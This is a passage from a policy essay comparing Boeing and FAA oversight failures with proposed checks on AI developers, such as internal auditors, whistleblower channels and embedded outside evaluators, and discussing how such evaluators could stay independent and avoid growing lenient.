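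Internal audit is better suited to stopping managers from deceiving the board than to stopping a company from deceiving the public. An internal auditor at Boeing could have found the 10-second simulator result and taken it to the directors. The directors might have demanded a redesign, but they could also have kept the result from the FAA. Directors of an AI developer preparing to sell shares may not want bad news published either.

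The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for obtaining assurance that their risk management is adequate, but they don't have to publish what the board learns. An outside auditor, such as the one Illinois will require, could ask for the internal auditors' reports and check whether the company acted on them. Internal auditors might write more cautiously as a result, but their records would still give the outside auditor a much better starting point.

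### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to work inside a developer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei named METR as a suitable organisation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving evaluators access like an employee's, according to Scripps News.

METR's study of Anthropic's pace of research looked much like embedded evaluation, but Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the work had begun well before the promise of embedded evaluators and was separate from it. In early November, he still described the embedded evaluators as a commitment and a good idea, not as people already at work.

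An embedded evaluator could hear about a problem while staff were still arguing over it and before anyone had written a report. Staff could mention something over lunch that they would never put in a formal complaint. Boeing's representatives were also this close to the work, but unlike theirs, an evaluator's salary and promotion would not depend on the developer. The evaluator would depend on the developer for access, so the terms of the access agreement matter a great deal.

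| Who reports | Who employs them | Who can remove them | Who reads the report first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing representative | Boeing | Boeing can end the job; the FAA can end the certification role | Usually Boeing's managers and advisers |
| Whistleblower who goes to a state attorney general | The developer | The developer, though the law forbids retaliation | The attorney general |
| User of OpenAI's internal channel | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
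| In-house internal auditor | The developer | The board, if the company's rules protect the auditor from managers | The board |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside organisation | The outside organisation; the developer too, if it can withdraw access | Depends on the agreement |

Of these five, only the whistleblower can be sure that someone outside the company will read the report before the company does. An embedded evaluator could have a similar advantage if the agreement let the evaluator send serious findings to a regulator and the developer at the same time. The developer could still ask for redactions before publication, but the regulator would already have the findings.

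Evaluators would also be outnumbered. The FAA had one engineer for about every 60 Boeing representatives, and those representatives were supposed to be helping the agency. Two or three evaluators at a developer with thousands of employees could attend only a small share of the meetings and read very few of the transcripts. They would do best to concentrate on a few decisions, such as whether to release a model or whether to stop a test after an alert.

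### When outsiders grow lenient

People who don't work for a company can still become too friendly to it. The House Committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including one about the MAX's rudder cables and another about the 787's lightning protection. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee wrote of the industry, "They just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want."

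Only a quarter of the FAA safety staff invited to take the survey responded, so the unhappiest may have been overrepresented. But the 2024 panel heard similar accounts from FAA staff, who described agreements between Boeing and FAA managers that overruled the agency's oversight team without consulting it.

An AI evaluator has another reason to be lenient, because a developer can refuse to invite it back. The investigators at OpenAI admitted that this possibility influenced some of their drafting. Someone who spends a year inside a company will also make friends there and may hope for a job.

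Evaluators that depend on a developer for access sometimes still criticize it. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast its work was accelerating, and published this criticism in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. But readers can't tell whether METR would have been harsher if it hadn't needed Anthropic's cooperation again.

A fixed term would help if the developer had to give a public reason for ending it early. Developers could also admit evaluators from more than one organisation, so that a lenient organisation would risk embarrassment when another found what it had missed. Rotating individual evaluators every year or two would limit friendships with the developer's staff, but each newcomer would need months to learn how the company worked. Barring evaluators from taking a job at the developer for a year afterwards would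 be simpler, though it might deter some of the few people qualified for the work.

Evaluators should also be free to publish their disagreements. The FAA's technical experts had often taken a stricter view than their managers, but the public learned this only after the crashes. Scripps News reported that METR's staff disagreed about some of their findings at Anthropic. A signed dissent would let readers see the strictest view as well as the one the team agreed on.
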